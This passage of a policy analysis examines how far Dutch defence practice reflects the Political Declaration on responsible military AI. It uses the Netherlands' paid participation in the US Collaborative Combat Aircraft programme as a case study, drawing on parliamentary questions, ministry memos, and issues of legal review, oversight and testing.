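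The Dutch position on paragraph E is more specific than the Declaration's "appropriate care". The Netherlands argued that more human control does not always make AI more responsible, and that states should decide case by case how much is needed. This allows for defensive systems that must react faster than a person can. It also makes compliance with the principle hard for outsiders to check, since any level of control could be right in a particular case.

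### Why a matching practice proves little

Suppose the Dutch ministry wants to buy software that picks out possible targets in drone footage. Its lawyers check whether using the software would be lawful. Its engineers test whether the software misidentifies some groups more often than others and keep records so that an auditor can trace mistakes. An observer could count these steps as meeting four of the ten measures (B, D, F and I).

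Yet the ministry would have had a reason to take each of these steps even if the Netherlands had never endorsed the Declaration. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which the Netherlands is a party, already required it to review new weapons. Six months before the endorsement, the ministry was already planning to audit and document its algorithms. NATO had also already covered bias and testing.

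According to DailyAI's *De NAVO komt met een herziene AI-strategie om bedreigingen te bestrijden*, NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is similar to paragraph J of the Declaration. A Dutch official who followed NATO's principles carefully would therefore satisfy much of the Declaration.

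There is some evidence that Dutch ministers look to NATO first. In May 2026, the two MPs asked whether the Netherlands should set its own standards for military AI instead of leaving them to outside powers. The ministers pointed to international law and NATO's principles, and then to REAIM and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as places to make new agreements, but did not mention the Declaration.

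The dates do not completely rule out American influence on the 2023 strategy. The Ministerie van Defensie's internal memo of 17 May 2023, *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027* (2023), records that officials updated the strategy after comments from the minister and after the REAIM summit in The Hague. They could have borrowed from the American text released there, but the memo mentions only the summit, which also produced the Call to Action.

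A Dutch policy that cites the Declaration as its reason would be better evidence, as would a record of the ministry changing a procedure after a meeting of the endorsing states. The documents discussed above contain neither.

### Overlap and secrecy

Overlapping commitments can make testing easier to fund and harder to cut. An official can argue that NATO, the Declaration and the ministry's own strategy all call for it, and a minister who cuts the budget then has to justify departing from all three. In their letter of 12 December 2025, the ministers made a similar point, saying that countries share knowledge and make their policies more coherent through NATO and the Partnership for Defense. For civilians in a war zone, whether the Dutch tested a targeting system also matters more than which document persuaded them to do so.

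This is a good defence of Dutch practice, but it does not excuse the thin reporting. A ministry can satisfy several texts with a single test, but outsiders cannot see that the test took place unless the ministry publishes something. The Declaration is where the Netherlands promised to release such information.

The other defence is that the ministry must keep some information secret, but ministers can inform parliament in private. In the same March 2026 answers, for example, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk declined to share a confidential personnel plan but offered MPs a closed briefing on it. MPs may have had similar briefings on AI.

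Still, secrecy is a poor reason not to say whether the audit norms planned in 2023 now exist, or which officials must approve high-consequence AI. The ministry published which Palantir employees may enter its network and what they can see there. In its 2023 strategy, it also wrote that it was important to communicate openly about technologies such as uncrewed autonomous systems, so that people could see how it guarantees their safe and responsible use. The ministry could meet that standard by stating which of the ten measures are backed by a Dutch rule, which would reveal little to an adversary.

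## A test in practice: the Dutch part in the US uncrewed combat aircraft programme

In April 2026, the Netherlands joined the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed combat aircraft with autonomous functions. The aircraft will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence joins US initiative on unmanned air systems* (2025), these aircraft could give a fighter longer sensor range and extra weapons, and fly high-risk missions over enemy territory. Two American companies, Anduril and General Atomics, supply the test aircraft for the first phase.

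The programme's aircraft clearly fall under the Declaration's term "military AI capabilities". Both governments have endorsed the Declaration, so the programme is a good place to look for its effects. However, it is only one programme, at an early stage, and its contracts are confidential. Public information about it comes from letters, press releases and answers to MPs, and a safeguard may well exist even if none of these documents mentions it.

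Dutch officials have differed in how autonomous they say the aircraft are. In October 2025, the ministry called the aircraft autonomous systems that fighter pilots control from their own planes. The state secretary for defence, Boswijk, wrote of a high degree of autonomy in March 2026 and of software for semi-autonomous operations in April. These descriptions could all be accurate, since a pilot might assign a task and leave the flying to software. But they leave open whether the pilot or the software would identify a target or decide to fire.

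### From a letter of intent to a paid place

Boswijk's predecessor, Gijs Tuinman, signed a letter of intent at the Dutch embassy in Washington on 16 October 2025. Tuinman said the Netherlands now had "total access" to the programme and could add its own requirements for the European theatre, according to Breaking Defense's *Netherlands joins US for drone wingmen development* (2025). A US Air Force official said more cautiously that the two countries would "explore opportunities" to develop, test and evaluate the technology together.

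Tuinman explained the decision to parliament in a letter from the Ministerie van Defensie on 19 December. The armed forces wanted to learn early about this kind of aircraft, and European projects were less advanced. He also linked the subject to a possible order for a sixth additional F-35, which the ministry had held back while it examined whether an uncrewed alternative could take the jet's place. Boswijk later said that the F-35 decision and the American programme were separate.

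On 18 March 2026, the Dutch investigative journalism programme Argos published a report with a headline saying that the Netherlands wanted to acquire American uncrewed combat aircraft "full of AI". The next day, Boswijk told parliament in a letter from the Ministry of Defence that he planned to sign a Letter of Acceptance, the contract through which the US government sells military goods and services to other states. The offer expired on 8 April. Boswijk said he was making an exception by informing MPs in advance, because he considered transparency especially important in this case.

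Dassen, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, asked whether questions from Argos had prompted the letter. In their written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Dassen and Boswijk, 2026), Boswijk cited the planned signature and transparency. He was a little more forthcoming with the defence committee, saying media coverage might have given the impression that the Netherlands was entering a development and purchase project like the F-35.

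According to Boswijk's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the ministry had expected to join the programme by buying two test aircraft. The United States instead asked for a sum equal to the price of two. In return, the ministry and two Dutch research institutes, TNO and the aerospace centre NLR, would receive test data and analyses, but the United States would own all the aircraft.

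Boswijk put the cost between €50 million and €250 million, a standard reporting band. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's internal memo *Verzoek PvdA-GL om nadere toelichting* (2025) gives a more precise figure of €67.5 million, which the ministry had reserved within MOBIUS, its own research project on uncrewed aircraft. The Netherlands can leave the programme early if it pays cancellation costs.

The US Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development*, which Airforce Technology dates to 23 April 2026, instead describes a partnership "to acquire prototype" aircraft, which would be part of the Dutch contribution. Both accounts may describe the same payment, if the Air Force spends the Dutch money on prototypes that it then owns. Boswijk's account is more specific about ownership.

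### Questions about AI and human judgment

Dassen and Jagtenberg, an MP for the liberal party D66, submitted written questions on 23 March, and the defence committee added 42 more. Boswijk answered them all on 7 April, one day before the offer expired.

Jagtenberg noted that the law on military AI was still at an early stage, and asked what Boswijk would do if the American AI did not meet Dutch or European standards. Jagtenberg and Boswijk's *Vragen van het lid Jagtenberg (D66) aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026) records his reply that the programme develops its software in an open architecture, which lets software from different makers run on the same aircraft. The ministry therefore keeps the option of developing software to Dutch or European standards with research institutes and companies. Such software could solve the problem if the Netherlands ever flies the aircraft, but Boswijk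 did not name the standards or say who would check the American software against them.

Dassen quoted a remark by Palmer Luckey of Anduril that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if using it lets someone claim that no robot decides who lives and who dies. He asked how comfortable Boswijk was with outsourcing military AI to such people. Boswijk replied that the Netherlands was not outsourcing anything, and declined to discuss remarks that did not concern the programme. He did not take the opportunity to say who would make life-and-death decisions for these aircraft, though the question was partly rhetorical.

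Jagtenberg returned to human judgment in the debate of 2 July. According to the Tweede Kamer's transcript, *Materieel*, she said that speed and scale must never be an excuse for abandoning international law, and that the Netherlands should build its principles into autonomous systems from the first design. She argued that a country that develops such systems itself keeps a say in the choices that go into them. Boswijk responded to the motions before the House but did not address this argument.

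### The text that ministers cited

In the April answers, Boswijk cited REAIM three times but never the Declaration. Dassen had asked how working with these companies fitted with the REAIM declaration, which he said the Netherlands had signed and the United States had not. That description matches *Pathways to Action*, the text from A Coruña. Boswijk answered that the US government, not the companies, owned the software, and that the Netherlands could develop software in line with REAIM.

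Dassen's wording explains that answer, but not the other two. When he asked about a statement by Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, that its AI would not be "woke", Boswijk replied that the Dutch ministry carries out its AI activities in line with REAIM. When the committee asked only how much money would go to American AI companies, Boswijk added that REAIM would always be the guiding text for the Netherlands.

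According to the Tweede Kamer's record of a debate on 10 June, he told MPs that the Netherlands applied its own norms and kept to an agreement on responsible AI, whose abbreviation he had forgotten. He thought that Brekelmans had initiated it as minister, so he almost certainly meant REAIM.

This was an odd choice for a joint project with the United States, because the Declaration lists measures that the Americans wrote themselves and that Boswijk could have asked them to meet. If ministers do not mention it even here, the ministry probably does not use it as its day-to-day standard.

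The internal decision memos do not cite the Declaration either. The December 2025 memo has "not applicable" under legal considerations. The April memo, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Feitelijke vragen van de vaste commissie voor Defensie* (2026), states that there are no special legal aspects, although it lists military AI among the recurring themes in MPs' questions. Both memos were requests for the state secretary to approve documents for parliament, so the legal entries may refer only to sending those documents. A memo on the decision to join could contain a fuller legal analysis.

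### Dependence on the United States

Dassen worried mainly about dependence. In a Tweede Kamer debate on 3 June, he compared the programme to the F-35 and argued that leaving becomes less likely once the armed forces have learned to work with a system. Jagtenberg shared the concern but did not want to withdraw, because the Netherlands could learn from the programme while developing an alternative.

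Boswijk answered that the Netherlands had no obligation to buy and that the open architecture prevented lock-in. He also acknowledged that the Dutch armed forces would for now depend on American knowledge, parts and support in some areas. The contract terms do not fully address Dassen's point about habit and integration, because leaving can become impractical even when the ministry is free to do so.

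The European options were weak, though perhaps less so than Boswijk suggested. He told parliament in March that the two large European fighter projects, the Future Combat Air System (France, Germany and Spain) and the Global Combat Air Programme (the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan), were at an early stage and offered no opening for research on uncrewed aircraft. The ministry had informal contacts with various parties but never formally asked to work with the Global Combat Air Programme. The defence committee pointed out that Airbus planned test flights with two uncrewed aircraft that year and wanted a working system for the German air force by 2029. Boswijk replied that no comparable European programme was open to the Netherlands.

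On 8 June, France and Germany abandoned their joint fighter project after a long dispute between the manufacturers Dassault and Airbus. Nieuws.nl's *Nieuw Frans-Duits gevechtsvliegtuig komt er niet* (2026) reported that cooperation on drones and sensors would continue. Two days later, Boswijk promised MPs that he would discuss European uncrewed aircraft with his German and French counterparts. He ruled out a purely Dutch aircraft as too expensive.

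In July, the MPs Jagtenberg, Van Lanschot and colleagues (2026) asked the government, in *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s*, to start a pilot project for a Dutch prototype. This time Boswijk did not oppose the idea and left the decision to the House. On 1 August, Nieuws.nl's *Nederlandse luchtvaart* (2026) reported that Dutch industry, led by the aircraft parts maker GKN Fokker, would develop a drone to support the F-35 and was discussing a production line with the ministry. Aviation Week's *Europe’s CCA Industry Moves Faster Than Its Clients* reports that government funding across Europe still falls short of industry's ambitions.

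A Dutch or European aircraft would give the Netherlands more control over design and testing, but the ministry would have to carry out more of the Declaration's measures itself.

### Legal review, senior oversight and testing

The Declaration covers development as well as use, so how much of it applies now depends partly on whether the Netherlands is developing the aircraft or only studying them. In April, Boswijk described a knowledge and innovation programme to which the procurement rules did not apply. In June, he told MPs that the Netherlands was taking part in developing highly autonomous combat aircraft, and the US Air Force also refers to "shared development" of autonomous capabilities. If the June description is correct, some of the Declaration's measures already apply to the Dutch contribution.

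Boswijk has not disclosed a legal review of the aircraft, and the MPs' written questions did not ask for one. The treaty duty in Article 36 covers a weapon's "study, development, acquisition or adoption", so it can begin well before a purchase. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether paying for another country's test data counts as studying a weapon. If the Netherlands decided to buy the aircraft, it would clearly need its own review, because the United States is not a party to the treaty and an American review would apply American obligations. A full review may also be premature while the design and its intended uses are still changing.

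Senior people have paid attention to the programme. One state secretary signed the letter of intent and another defended the agreement in parliament. Civil servants coordinated the April memo, which was about what to tell MPs, with the chief of defence and the legal department. But the ministry has not said which official follows the development of the AI, or who could object if it went wrong.

The United States owns the aircraft, so it has most of the duty to oversee their development. At the research stage, the Dutch duty covers only what the Netherlands contributes, such as requirements for European operations or software that TNO and NLR help to develop. If the Netherlands fielded the aircraft, its duty would extend to how it used the whole system.

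Parliament would have a larger role in any later investment, which Boswijk promised would go through the normal procurement process, including letters to the House. He considered the current agreement exempt from a motion that asked ministers to report planned purchases from outside the EU, because the Netherlands was not buying equipment. In July, Dassen proposed a motion to close this gap by requiring a separate letter before any further step in the programme. Boswijk advised the House to reject Dassen's motion, although his civil servants had written in April that the ministry should take account of parliament's need for information before any next steps.

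**Testing and safeguards.** The two governments have disclosed most about testing. Dutch participants will learn alongside Americans at an experimental unit headquartered at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The US Air Force uses the unit to refine the aircraft's autonomy in realistic scenarios. Boswijk told MPs in June that the programme gave the Netherlands extensive access to test and simulation data.

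Boswijk had been much vaguer in April, when the committee asked whether the Dutch would receive test results, simulations, software data or only general information, and whether the United States could restrict or withdraw access. He left the details to a further agreement, which he expected the two governments to work out around the middle of 2026. Neither government has described the criteria for a successful test, the results so far, or how a pilot could stop an aircraft that behaved in unintended ways.

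For now, the Americans have to run the tests and build in the safeguards, since the Netherlands has no aircraft of its own to test or switch off. Early access could still help the Dutch keep their promises later, because a buyer who has seen how a system failed during development can design better tests than one who sees only the finished product. If the Netherlands bought the aircraft, it would have to test them for its own missions and alongside its own F-35s. If it then installed Dutch or European software, as Boswijk suggested it could, it would have to test that too, because the American results would not cover it.
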